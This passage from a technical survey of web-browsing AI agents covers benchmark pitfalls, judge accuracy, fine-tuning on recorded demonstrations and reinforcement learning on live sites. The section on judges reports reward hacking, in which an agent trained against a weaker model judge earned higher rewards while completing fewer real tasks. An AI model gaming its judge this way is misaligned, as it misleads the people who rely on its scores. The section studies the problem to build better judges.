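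The scaffold alone can change results a great deal, though the rows differ in other ways too. On the test tasks in *WebHarbor*, GPT-5.5 passed 26.9% with a simple screenshot interface and 79.7% with OpenCode, a coding agent that also had tools for operating the screen. The older GPT-4.1 did better with the simple interface, passing 26.4% compared with 1.0% with OpenCode.

**Step limits.** Gupta and colleagues found that the Gemini agent scored ten points higher on Online-Mind2Web when allowed 100 steps instead of 30. Even 100 steps can be too few for long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that limit on 39% of Odysseys tasks, and Jang and colleagues found that it completed many more tasks when allowed 200 steps.

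*WebHarbor* reports that changes to websites had made 22% of WebVoyager tasks outdated. On Online-Mind2Web, bot detection blocked about 38% of tasks. If an agent completes 70% of the tasks it can reach, and blocked tasks count as failures, its score falls to 0.62 × 70% ≈ 43%.

Researchers handle these problems differently:

- Gupta and colleagues change old dates, use a hosted browser that can solve some CAPTCHAs, and allow up to ten retries after a browser error.
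- Awadallah and colleagues also update old tasks, and they run blocked ones a second time without the hosted browser.
- Tang and colleagues count blocked attempts as failures. These made up 9 of the 100 attempts they examined.
- *WebHarbor* leaves invalid attempts out of the score.

Leaving out blocked tasks is fairer to the agent, but it changes which tasks the score covers. In one *WebHarbor* comparison of three agents, only 139 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks were valid for all three, and 128 of those only required finding information. *WebHarbor*'s 4-billion-parameter agent scored 70.4% after such exclusions, so its score can't be compared directly with MolmoWeb 2's 75.3%.

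**Judges.** Steel.dev puts WebJudge's agreement with people at about 85%. Its list also has scores from both kinds of judge for several systems:

| System | People | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Yutori Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

WebJudge gave lower scores than people did to three systems and a higher score to the fourth, so no fixed correction would convert one score into the other. People ranked Claude 4.0 above Claude 4.5, but WebJudge's scores reversed that order.

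Jang and colleagues had people grade 120 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 at Odysseys tasks. Judging each requirement separately gave the same result as the human graders on 92.6% of attempts. The Online-Mind2Web judge, which gives one verdict on a whole attempt, matched them on 75.2%. It rejected 30% of the attempts that people graded as successes, and 16% of the attempts it passed were failures according to the human graders. Its agreement with people is usually 85%, and it probably did worse here because Odysseys tasks are much longer than those it was designed for.

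Using a model as the judge can also change an experiment's conclusion. *WebHarbor* compares its trained agent with the model it started from on the same 306 test tasks. The gain was 0.9 points, from 29.1% to 30.0%, when a program checked the final state and answer, but 6.0 points, from 35.5% to 41.5%, when a judge based on GPT-5.6 did the scoring.

Tang and colleagues report that their automatic judge passed 33.3% of BrowserForge-4B's attempts, but in a sample of 100, only 11 ended with the agent finishing properly. Some of the others may have reached the right page and then kept clicking, which a judge could accept even though a user might not.

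### What a clean test requires

A clean test of unseen websites would meet five conditions:

1. The developers keep whole sites out of the fine-tuning data, including copies of them and tasks modelled on them, and publish both lists of sites.
2. They test the starting model on the same sites. This doesn't remove what it learned in pretraining, but it separates that from the effect of fine-tuning. New sites with invented content would be a stricter check.
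3. They also test the agent on known sites, and use the starting model's scores to allow for differences in difficulty.
4. Every agent gets the same tasks, dates, scaffold, step limit and number of attempts. Blocked tasks appear separately in the results, and comparisons use the tasks that all the agents could reach.
5. A program checks the final state where possible. Otherwise, people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each agent.

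Offline copies make the fourth and fifth conditions much easier to meet. In *WebHarbor*, four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on copies of WebVoyager's sites than on the live ones, but ranked in the same order. Four agents are too few to show that copies always preserve a ranking.

The test also has to be large enough. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error for one run of *n* independent tasks is about

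1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

which is 5.7 points either way for 300 tasks and 8.3 points for 139. Repeating the run reduces the part of this error that comes from the agent's random choices, but it doesn't add new tasks or sites. Tasks on the same site also tend to succeed or fail together, because one confusing menu can spoil several of them. For a claim about new websites, the number of sites therefore matters more than the number of tasks. WebVoyager has 643 tasks but only 15 sites.

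## What recorded demonstrations teach about unseen websites

Fine-tuned agents now improve on websites they never trained on. In January 2024, Zheng and colleagues, who built the agent SeeAct on GPT-4V, reported that fine-tuned models did better than large models working from a prompt alone only on sites in the training data, and did worse on other sites. Developers have since trained on many more websites, with stronger teachers and starting models. The gains on unseen sites vary a lot, and few experiments isolate their cause.

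### Fine-tuned and prompted models on Mind2Web

A month before the SeeAct result, Hong and colleagues published figures more favorable to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned CogAgent on Mind2Web's training recordings and tested it on the dataset's three held-out groups. The table gives the share of steps each model got right. The text models read a cleaned-up version of the HTML.

| Model | Input | New tasks, known sites | New sites, known domains | New domains |
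|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted with examples | text | 36.2% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | text | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| LLaMA2-70B, fine-tuned | text | 55.8% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| CogAgent, fine-tuned | screenshots | 62.3% | 54.0% | 59.4% |

Every fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 in all three groups. This doesn't directly contradict Zheng and colleagues, because their GPT-4V agent also received the screenshot and was probably stronger.

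GPT-4 had not trained on any of these recordings, yet it scored 6.1 points lower on the new sites than on the known ones, so the tasks on the new sites were probably harder. Flan-T5-XL fell by 13.1 points, CogAgent by 8.3 and LLaMA2-70B by 4.2. If GPT-4's fall is a fair measure of the difference in difficulty, knowing the sites added about 7 points to Flan-T5-XL's score, 2 to CogAgent's and none to LLaMA2-70B's. Dependence on familiar sites may have been more a weakness of the smaller text models of the time than of fine-tuning itself.

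### BrowserForge: one recording per website

Mind2Web covers 137 websites, and AgentTrek's tutorial recordings cover 127. To widen this range, Tang and colleagues released BrowserForge in August 2026, with 203,238 trajectories, each from a different website.

Their program draws addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It drops pages that don't load, have almost no content or overlap with the benchmarks, and opens the rest in up to 300 browsers at once. On each page, the model Qwen3-VL-235B proposes three tasks, checks them against the page and keeps the one that looks most feasible. The prompt rules out tasks that need an account, a login or a payment. A second agent then attempts the task, taking 8.8 steps on average.

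About 600,000 steps remain after filtering, and Tang and colleagues trained on 200,000 of them. The training set therefore holds about 20,000 trajectories from about 20,000 websites, a tenth of the headline figure but still far more sites than most other sets include.

They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3.5 for three passes over the data. Success on Online-Mind2Web rose from 25.7% to 33.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 29.3% to 38.0% for the 9-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs of 300 tasks is

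√(0.257 × 0.743 / 300 + 0.333 × 0.667 / 300) = 3.7 points

so the gain of 7.7 points is about twice its standard error. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

The smaller model gained 7.5 points on recorded Mind2Web steps in the cross-task group, 6.4 in the cross-website group and 2.9 in the cross-domain group. None of these steps were in its training data.

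To check whether any large training set would have helped as much, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the same smaller model on an equal amount of existing open-source web recordings, with the same number of passes over the data.

| Training data for Qwen3.5-4B | Mind2Web steps correct |
|---|---|
| none | 38.2% |
| open-source recordings | 32.7% |
| BrowserForge | 41.3% |

BrowserForge led by 8.6 points, and neither the training recipe nor the amount of data explains the lead. But more than half of it arose because training on the open-source recordings made the model worse than it was without any training. BrowserForge improved on the untrained model by only 3.1 points here, compared with 5.6 in the main results, where BrowserForge-4B scored 43.8%.

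The two training sets differ in more than their websites. BrowserForge's steps were filtered, and a language model rewrote their reasoning in one consistent style. Tang and colleagues credit both the range of websites and the cleaning, but this comparison can't separate their effects.

A second set of runs shows how much the cleaning matters. Each run fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on BrowserForge data and tested it on Online-Mind2Web.

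| Version of the BrowserForge data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 25.7% |
| raw recordings | 24.0% |
| only recordings that ended properly | 27.0% |
| only recordings that a judge accepted | 29.0% |
| both filters, original reasoning | 31.0% |
| both filters, rewritten reasoning | 33.3% |

The raw recordings also came from a very wide range of websites, but training on them didn't help at all, so variety alone was not enough. Tang and colleagues have not tested whether variety is necessary, which would require training on equally clean data from, say, 200 websites and from 20,000.

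Tang and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 1,000 steps to 200,000. Success on Online-Mind2Web was 27.3% with 100,000 steps and 33.3% with all 200,000. The first 100,000 steps added 1.7 points, or five tasks, and the second 100,000 added 6.0, or eighteen tasks. Tang and colleagues see no sign of saturation and fit a smooth curve to the points. But doubling the data raised the total gain from 1.7 points to 7.7, and growth that fast can't continue for long. With 300 tasks, the scores could also easily be off by a few points in either direction.

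The curve for recorded steps is harder to interpret. It starts at 23.1% for the untrained model, but the results table lists 44.1% for the same model under the scoring that matches the curve's end point. If the table is right, the model trained on 100,000 steps scored 41.8%, lower than the untrained one.

Each recording in BrowserForge comes from a new website, so its curve can't separate the effect of more recordings from the effect of more websites. The curve doesn't conflict with MolmoWeb's flat one, because MolmoWeb was also still improving quickly at this size, and its gains shrank only between about 13,000 and 134,000 trajectories.

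Covering many websites also doesn't guarantee a wide variety of tasks. *SynthAgent* (2025) rates the variety of 100 sample tasks from several generation methods on a scale from 0 to 100. Explorer's method, which proposes its first task from a site's homepage, scored 54. OS-Genesis, which explores at random and derives the tasks afterwards, scored 83. BrowserForge writes each task from a single page, so its tasks may be less varied than its websites.

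The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 started from the same model as BrowserForge-9B but scored 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, against 38.0%. Different judges scored the two agents, and Fara-1.5 had probably trained on some of the test sites, but the 25-point gap is too large to come from the judges alone. Fara-1.5 also trained on about eight times as many recorded steps, with a very strong teacher, and its live sites came from a large index of public web addresses, so the comparison can't show how much the number of websites contributed.

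**Remaining failures.** Tang and colleagues sorted 100 of BrowserForge-4B's attempts by how they ended. In 29, the agent clicked the same point at least four times while the page stayed the same. In 22, it kept going back to earlier pages, and 20 ended in a long run of scrolling. These 71 attempts failed through repetition, and a strange layout was rarely the cause.

As with MolmoWeb, filtering out failed attempts leaves few examples of recovering from mistakes. The agent also sees only the current screenshot and a list of its past actions, so it can't compare the page before and after a click.

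### Six websites and a strong teacher

Lù and Reddy did nearly the opposite, using many tasks on very few sites. They used WebArena's six self-hosted sites: a forum, a shop, the shop's administration panel, a copy of GitLab, an encyclopedia and a map. Gemini 3 Pro explored each site as each of 250 invented users and wrote two tasks from each exploration, for a total of 3,000. It also wrote hints describing what success would look like, such as a confirmation message on the settings page. Another copy of Gemini attempted the tasks without the hints, and a judge that had the hints accepted 2,322 attempts.

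The recorded demonstrations supplied 16,353 training steps. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B scored 41.5% on WebArena, which used new tasks on the same six sites, so this score measures generalization to new tasks. The other benchmarks test how well the training transfers to unseen websites.

| Benchmark | What is new to the agent | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | tasks | 31.0% | 41.5% | 51.2% |
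| VisualWebArena | tasks that involve images, some sites | 28.5% | 33.9% | 49.0% |
| WorkArena, level 1 | the whole platform | 33.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| WorkArena++, level 2 | the whole platform, with longer tasks | 2.2% | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| MiniWoB | small practice pages | 63.2% | 69.0% | 74.7% |

Both WorkArena benchmarks run on ServiceNow, a platform for office work whose layout and forms look nothing like the training sites. The agent gained 18.2 points there on short tasks, such as creating a record, filtering a list or ordering from a catalogue, compared with 10.5 points on the sites it had trained on. If the recordings had mainly taught it where things are on six websites, the gain on ServiceNow should have been smaller.

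VisualWebArena is weaker evidence because it extends WebArena and also includes a shop and a forum. On the longer ServiceNow tasks, the agent's successes rose from about 4 to 18 out of 185. Without fine-tuning, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 matched the fine-tuned agent on WebArena and completed almost twice as many of the ServiceNow tasks.

Lù and Reddy suggest that six sites are enough because they contain the basic operations that recur across the web, such as filling in forms, reading tables and searching. They contrast their six sites with InSTA, a project with tasks for 150,000 websites. They did not train on more sites, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

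Adding more recordings from the same six sites brought smaller gains. The agent completed 37.0% of WebArena tasks after training on 715 recorded trajectories, 40.2% after 1,430 and 41.5% after 2,322.

The teacher's quality made a clearer difference. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 69% to 85% of the generated tasks, depending on the site, while the weaker Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 17% to 53%. Flash's recordings contained more training steps (22,707 in one setting), but students trained on them did substantially worse on WebArena.

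### Choosing steps within a recording

Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues kept the websites fixed and changed which steps the model trained on. Their method, WEASEL, is based on the idea that long recordings contain many repetitive or irrelevant steps, which encourage a model to memorise details of particular sites. It keeps 10,000 of AgentTrek's 52,000 steps.

For each trajectory, WEASEL looks for the set *J* of a given number of steps that maximises

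*F*(*J*) = Σⱼ Φ(*j*) + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ *D*(*i*, *j*)

Φ(*j*) is the importance of step *j*, measured by how close the page's text is in meaning to the task. *D*(*i*, *j*) is the difference between steps *i* and *j*. It is the larger of two differences, one between their pages and one between their recorded answers, each made up of a reason and an action. All the comparisons use BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues set λ, the weight on diversity, to 1.

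Suppose the task is to find a museum's opening hours, and the program may keep two of these three steps:

- A, the search results, with an importance of 0.60
- B, the same results after the agent has closed a cookie notice, with 0.58
- C, the museum's visitor page, with 0.50

A and B differ by only 0.05, A and C by 0.40, and B and C by 0.38. A and B together score 0.60 + 0.58 + 0.05 = 1.23, B and C score 1.46, and A and C score 1.50. The program keeps A and C because they have the highest score, although B is closer to the task than C.

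A long trajectory has too many possible sets of steps to check them all, so the program starts with the best pair and repeatedly adds the step that raises the score most. Diversity counts for more as the set grows, because ten steps have ten importance scores but 45 pairs to compare for diversity.

The table gives success on WebArena-Lite, whose sites are new to agents trained on AgentTrek.

| Training steps | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
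|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.5% | 6.7% | 16.4% |
| all 52,000 | 10.9% | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| 10,000 at random | 9.1% | 8.5% | 16.5% |
| 10,000 chosen by a language model | 8.5% | 6.7% | 19.4% |
| 10,000 chosen by WEASEL | 14.5% | 11.5% | 21.2% |

WEASEL had the highest score for all three models, and it cut the training time for Qwen2.5-7B from 136 hours to 12, partly by shortening the pages. The differences in success are small in absolute terms. For Qwen2.5-7B, success rates of 14.5% and 9.1% correspond to 24 and 15 tasks. On the full WebArena benchmark of 812 tasks, the lead over random steps shrinks to 9.5% against 8.1%.

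For Qwen3-8B, the last row also includes the benefit of reasons that the student wrote itself. Without those reasons, WEASEL's steps did hardly better than random ones.

The method compares steps only within one trajectory, so it can't detect that half of the recordings come from the same few sites, although Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues present it as a way to cover more varied websites. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B therefore came from better use of the same 127 sites, much as cleaning improved the results from BrowserForge.

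### Agents that read text and agents that read pixels

These agents differ in what they receive, which affects how far their results apply to screenshot agents.

| Agent | Input | Sites in the training data | Test on new sites | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserForge-4B | screenshot | about 20,000 | Online-Mind2Web | 25.7% | 33.3% |
| BrowserForge-9B | screenshot | about 20,000 | Online-Mind2Web | 29.3% | 38.0% |
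| Qwen2.5-7B with WEASEL | accessibility tree | up to 127 | WebArena-Lite | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with WEASEL | accessibility tree | up to 127 | WebArena-Lite | 16.4% | 21.2% |
| Lù and Reddy's 9B agent | tree and screenshot | 6 | WorkArena, level 1 | 33.3% | 51.5% |

Recorded demonstrations help most on a new platform when the agent can read the accessibility tree. There, a button has the role "button" and a name on every site, so a habit such as opening the filter menu before scrolling through a list transfers directly. An agent that works from screenshots first has to recognise the filter menu, which may be a funnel icon on one site and a sidebar on another.

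Six websites may therefore be enough to train an agent that has the tree but too few for one that works only from pixels. None of these groups trained both kinds of agent on the same recordings. Text agents can also learn habits that are too narrow, as did the agent that Ishmam and Marino trained on a single old web design.

### From famous sites to less common tasks

In tests by Awadallah and colleagues, the 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 completed 86.6% of tasks on WebVoyager's famous sites and 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web's popular sites. On WebTailBench v1.5, it reached the correct final state on 32.3% of tasks.

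This doesn't necessarily show that the agent struggles on unfamiliar sites, because WebTailBench's tasks are uncommon but its sites may not be, and its judge is stricter about the final state. Two general models that never trained on Fara-1.5's recordings give a rough measure of how much harder the benchmark is. They are GPT-5.4, the teacher, and the older GPT-5, which worked from numbered labels on screenshots.

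| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-1.5, 9 billion | 86.6% | 63.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (teacher) | 93.4% | 83.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 90.6% | 57.7% | 45.1% |

From WebVoyager to WebTailBench, the teacher's score fell by 36 points and the student's by 54. Falls in percentage points are hard to compare when scores start near 100%, so odds are a better measure. For a success rate *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), the number of successes per failure. On WebVoyager, the teacher's odds are 0.934 / 0.066 = 14.2 and the student's are 0.866 / 0.134 = 6.5, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio is 2.9 on Online-Mind2Web and 2.8 on WebTailBench.

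By this measure, the student was no further behind its teacher on uncommon tasks than on tasks from popular sites, so most of the fall from 63.4% to 32.3% can be attributed to harder tasks and stricter scoring. Fara-1.5 came closest to its teacher on WebVoyager, where familiarity with the sites was most likely to help. However, the teacher may also be less familiar with obscure sites than with famous ones, in which case unfamiliarity would explain part of its own fall.

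Fara-1.5 beat GPT-5 by 5.7 points on Online-Mind2Web but trailed it by 12.8 points on WebTailBench. Even the 27-billion-parameter Fara-1.5, at 40.2%, was behind GPT-5 on WebTailBench. The small fine-tuned agent led on popular sites and the large prompted model led on less common tasks, much as Zheng and colleagues found in 2024.

The progress from Fara-7B to Fara-1.5 suggests the same conclusion. Fara-1.5 had better recordings, a stronger teacher and a better starting model. Its odds of success were 3.3 times those of Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web, 2.3 times on WebVoyager and only 1.5 times on WebTailBench.

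Fara-1.5 mostly took reasonable steps on the uncommon tasks. It passed the step-by-step check on 64.5% of them, close to GPT-5's 69.2%, but only half of those ended in the correct final state, compared with about two thirds for GPT-5. An agent that couldn't navigate unfamiliar pages would also fail the step-by-step check. Fara-1.5 more often seems to navigate correctly but get a detail wrong, such as a date or a choice of room. Long tasks give it more chances to make such mistakes.

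Fara-7B, whose recordings came only from the open web, completed 18.8% of tasks on six simulated sites for purposes such as email and calendars, while the GPT-5.4 agent completed 79.4%. Poor generalisation may explain only part of this gap, because Awadallah and colleagues had trained Fara-7B never to go past steps such as sending a message, which prevented it from completing some of the tasks.

### What carries over to a new site

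Fine-tuning could improve an agent on new sites by teaching habits that work on most interfaces or by making the agent better at finding elements. It could also do little more than let the starting model use what it already knew about the web.

The habits explanation has the best support. Qwen2.5-7B improved on new sites after training on text alone, without ever having to find a point on a screen. Lù and Reddy's agent could read element names from the tree, so better pointing is an unlikely reason for its gain on ServiceNow. Lù and Reddy also give an example of a useful habit. Asked about an order in the shop's administration panel, the untrained model browsed filters for ten actions and returned the wrong order. The trained model opened the right order from the dashboard and answered after two actions. However, that panel was a training site, so the agent may have already known the dashboard.

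Part of the apparent habit may be practice with the software around the model. Lù and Reddy recorded their data and ran all five benchmarks through the same program, BrowserGym, so the student may have learned how to write valid actions for it. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because a few hundred recordings should have been enough to learn that. Their figures imply that a student trained on 285 trajectories scored about 32% on WebArena, one point above the untrained model, and that most of the gain came from later recordings. Very small models may be an exception, since the 2-billion-parameter student rose from 11.8% to 38.6% on MiniWoB's practice pages but only from 4.2% to 6.7% on the short ServiceNow tasks.

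Better grounding helps screenshot agents that start out weak. Hong and colleagues varied CogAgent's pretraining before fine-tuning it on Mind2Web. Raising the image resolution in stages from 224 to 1120 pixels raised its step score from 34.6% to 41.4%. Adding exercises in locating things in images, along with 400,000 web page screenshots and questions about their elements, raised it to 54.2%, a gain almost twice as large. The added data also exposed the model to many page layouts, so the gain doesn't come only from better pointing.

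Grounding explains less of the gain in newer models. Tang and colleagues trained only the language model of their BrowserForge agents and left the vision encoder and adapter unchanged, so the gain can't come from the encoder reading the image better. The language model may have become better at turning what the encoder finds into coordinates. But the repeated clicks in 29 of 100 attempts suggest that the trained agent often still missed its target.

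A model's prior knowledge largely determines how well it performs after fine-tuning, though it can't explain why the same model improves with fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B completed 16.4% of WebArena-Lite tasks, more than Qwen2.5-7B did after its best fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-9B, the base model for Fara-1.5, needed only a little fine-tuning to become a fairly good web agent.

Demonstrations also do little for a model that lacks basic skills. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) describes agents that explore websites and train on the actions whose results they predicted wrongly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 0.6% to 7.9% on a sample of WebVoyager tasks, which would be from one task to thirteen if the sample had 165. LLaVA-NeXT-8B, an older model, trained on tasks drawn from such explorations of 19 real sites and still completed none of the test tasks. The test was hard, since even GPT-4o completed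 only 9.6% of the tasks.

The explanations therefore partly complement each other. A strong starting model already encodes what a checkout page is and what a filter does, and recordings train it to use that knowledge one step at a time. This would also explain why clean recordings from six sites can help on a seventh, while raw recordings from a huge number of sites may not help at all.

### Tutorials at test time

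If an agent doesn't know a particular site, a developer can supply that knowledge during the task instead of during training. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, using tutorials made of text and sometimes screenshots. Their tests cover desktop software, so the results apply to websites only by analogy.

Each of 360 tasks from OSWorld-Verified had its own tutorial. For 110 tasks, a person found a tutorial online and followed it to confirm that it completed the task. For the other 250, Gemini 3.8 Flash received the task and the first screenshot, searched the web, and wrote a tutorial. The agent had 15 steps per task.

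| Model | Without a tutorial | With a tutorial | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.0% | 40.6% | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.5% | 47.8% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.4% | 60.7% | 3.3 |

The gain shrinks as the model gets stronger, probably because a stronger model already knows more of the procedures. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gain is hardly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Nguyen and colleagues also had a judge choose among three proposed actions at each step. When the judge and the agent both had the tutorial, this added one or two points for the two smaller Qwen models and four for Qwen3-VL-32B. They then gave the judge real screenshots of each action's result, which is the best information that any prediction could provide. With a tutorial present, the screenshots made almost no difference. The judge often failed to recognise whether a task was complete, even when shown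 the outcome.

These gains are probably close to the most that written help can offer, because each tutorial was written or chosen for the exact task. A user with an unusual request on a small shop's website will rarely find such a tutorial. Gemini's tutorials are also effectively plans from a different and possibly stronger model that has already looked at the screen, so part of the benefit may come from Gemini's planning rather than from documentation.

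Instructions can also be wrong or out of date, especially after a site has been redesigned. Fu et al. (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, tested language-model agents with guidance that varied in accuracy and relevance, including WebArena tasks with noisy or vague instructions taken from demonstrations, and found serious failures. An agent with a tutorial for an older version of a site has to check each instruction against the current page, and repeated clicks on an unchanged page suggest that current agents are not good at this.

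## Practice on live and simulated websites

Recorded demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so many developers then train the agent with reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The agent's own attempts include wrong clicks and the pages they lead to, and when it recovers and finishes the task, training reinforces the recovery too.

Results from repeated attempts suggest how much a model could gain from practice. MolmoWeb-8B completed 35.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in one attempt and 60.5% when the best of four attempts counted. On WebVoyager, its best-of-four score was 94.7%. Practice can make the successful sequences of actions more probable without new demonstrations. It helps less on tasks where every attempt fails, because it needs some successes to build on.

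### One round of practice

*OpenWebRL* describes practice on live websites in detail. Its main agent, OpenWebRL-4B, starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program draws tasks from a pool of about 2,200.
2. The agent attempts each task several times in separate live browsers. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
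3. A judge, GPT-4.1, receives the instruction, the record of actions, recent screenshots and the final answer, and decides whether the attempt succeeded.
4. Training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more probable and failed ones less so. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

A successful attempt gets a positive reward, one that ends because of repeated formatting errors gets a negative reward, and any other failure gets zero. Training took about 54,000 attempts, and the judge's verdicts cost about $545 in a typical run.

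### The policy gradient

Let τ be one attempt, *R*(τ) its reward, and *P*(τ) the probability that the current model produces it. Training aims to raise the average reward, *J* = Σ *P*(τ) *R*(τ), where the sum runs over all possible attempts.

The probability of an attempt is the product of two kinds of factors: the probabilities of the model's outputs, and those of the website's responses. The website's responses don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out when one asks how changing the parameters would change *J*. The result is the policy gradient:

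∇*J* = E[ *R*(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ) ]

Here *y*ₜ is the thought and action at step *t*, *h*ₜ is everything in the model's input at that step, E is the average over the model's own attempts, and ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the parameters. For each attempt, the program computes the parameter change that would make that attempt's outputs more probable and scales it by the reward.

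If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failures contribute nothing, and the method amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the agent's own successes. *WebGym*, a large training environment for web agents, and *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both use this version.

*OpenWebRL* also learns from failures, by comparing attempts at the same task, much as some methods for training pointing do. The weight of attempt *i* is

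*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. If one of four attempts succeeds, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so the success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If three succeed, each success gets +0.58 and the failure −1.73. A rare success on a hard task therefore counts for a lot, as does a rare failure on an easy one. The method also limits how far one round can move the model. Once an output is 1.28 times as probable as before, or 0.8 times, pushing it further in the same direction brings no benefit.

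Every step of an attempt gets the same weight, even if a failed attempt has nine sensible steps and one bad one. This works only because, over many attempts, sensible steps occur more often in the successful ones.

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward, so the program discards such groups. With four attempts and a success rate of *p*, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 1 − *p*⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁴. This is 88% for a task that the agent completes half the time, but only 8% for one that it completes one time in fifty. Training therefore concentrates on tasks that the agent can sometimes do, and an agent that can do very little has few tasks to learn from.

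### Demonstrations first, then practice

For this reason, *OpenWebRL* begins with a small amount of supervised fine-tuning. A much larger open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, attempted each candidate task four times, and the researchers kept a recording of the shortest successful attempt. They then fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on 412 of these recordings, from 70 websites.

| Model and stage | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
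|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| 4B, after demonstrations | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| 4B, after practice | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| 8B, untrained | 61.3% | 38.7% | 44.0% |
| 8B, after demonstrations | 66.2% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| 8B, after practice | 73.8% | 67.0% | 65.3% |

On Online-Mind2Web, the demonstrations added 15 points to the smaller model's score and practice added another 20. The researchers removed from their training pool any tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks, but did not exclude the benchmarks' websites. The table therefore shows that practice helps with new tasks on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar sites.

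Practice without demonstrations worked less well, especially on hard tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 22.3 points on Online-Mind2Web's hard tasks when it practised after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and 2.3 points when it practised without fine-tuning. A model that started from 1,900 demonstrations improved quickly at first, but levelled off below one that started from 412. The researchers suspect that imitating many demonstrations leaves a model less able to change. However, they selected the larger set less strictly, so lower-quality demonstrations could also explain the result.

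The agent's behaviour changed in ways consistent with learning from mistakes. Its average attempt at an Online-Mind2Web task shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9. The share of steps in which it reasoned about an obstacle, such as a pop-up or a failed click, rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. The browser software helps by returning a short message after each action, such as a notice that a scroll had no effect. Without these messages, a model that practised with a 15-step limit scored 57.0% on Online-Mind2Web instead of 65.0%. Without its own earlier reasoning in the input, it scored 41.3%.

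Repeated attempts still help OpenWebRL-4B after practice, and its best-of-four score is above 90% on all three benchmarks. Its best-of-several scores are also higher than they were before practice, so practice enabled the agent to do new tasks as well as making it more consistent on tasks it could already do sometimes.

In the last stage of training, Ai2 had MolmoWeb 2 practice on live websites. A judge evaluated each whole attempt in one call, rather than making a call for every screenshot. Attempts vary widely in length, so the program updates the model from finished attempts while other browsers are still running. Ai2 reports that this made each training step about three times as fast.

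Practice raised the 27-billion-parameter MolmoWeb 2 model's score on Online-Mind2Web from 64.8% to 75.3%. On the longer tasks of Odysseys, the share it completed perfectly rose from 37.8% to 46.0%, a gain of about 16 tasks out of 200. These gains are smaller than OpenWebRL-4B's, but MolmoWeb 2 started from a much higher score. Neither result separates sites the agent had practised on from new ones.

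### What the judge lets through

Because an agent in training learns whatever earns the reward, it can learn to win the judge's approval without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. When *OpenWebRL* replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the agent earned higher rewards during training but completed far fewer test tasks. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts labeled with GPT-4.1's verdicts. This judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of new attempts, and the agent trained with it scored 68.3% on average, compared with 68.4% for the agent trained with GPT-4.1.

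Zhou and colleagues had more success with an untrained small judge. Qwen2-VL-7B completes only 1.4% of WebVoyager tasks, yet a 7-billion-parameter agent improved from 14.9% to 21.7% on those sites when Qwen2-VL-7B both proposed its practice tasks and judged its attempts. Judging a task can be easier than doing it; for example, checking a shopping cart in a final screenshot is easier than filling the cart. The agents in that study were also weaker than OpenWebRL-4B and may not have been good enough to find the judge's weaknesses.

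Results also depend on what the judge is asked to evaluate. Zhou and colleagues ask only whether the outcome is right, based on the last three screenshots and the final answer. When they had a model judge each step and trained the agent on the approved steps, the agent became worse than before practice because the judge approved too many steps. Their preferred judge's verdicts differed from people's on 8.6% of attempts.

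*WebGym* breaks each task into a list of facts for the judge to check. One task is to name the food groups that the Whole30 diet eliminates and give the programme's reasons for each. An agent listed the groups correctly but gave only general reasons. A judge given only the task description accepted the attempt, but a judge given the list rejected it, as did a person. However, lists written by a language model can be too strict, and correct attempts then receive no reward.

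### Tests on sites outside the practice set

Three studies tested agents on websites where they had not practised, though each defined the comparison differently.

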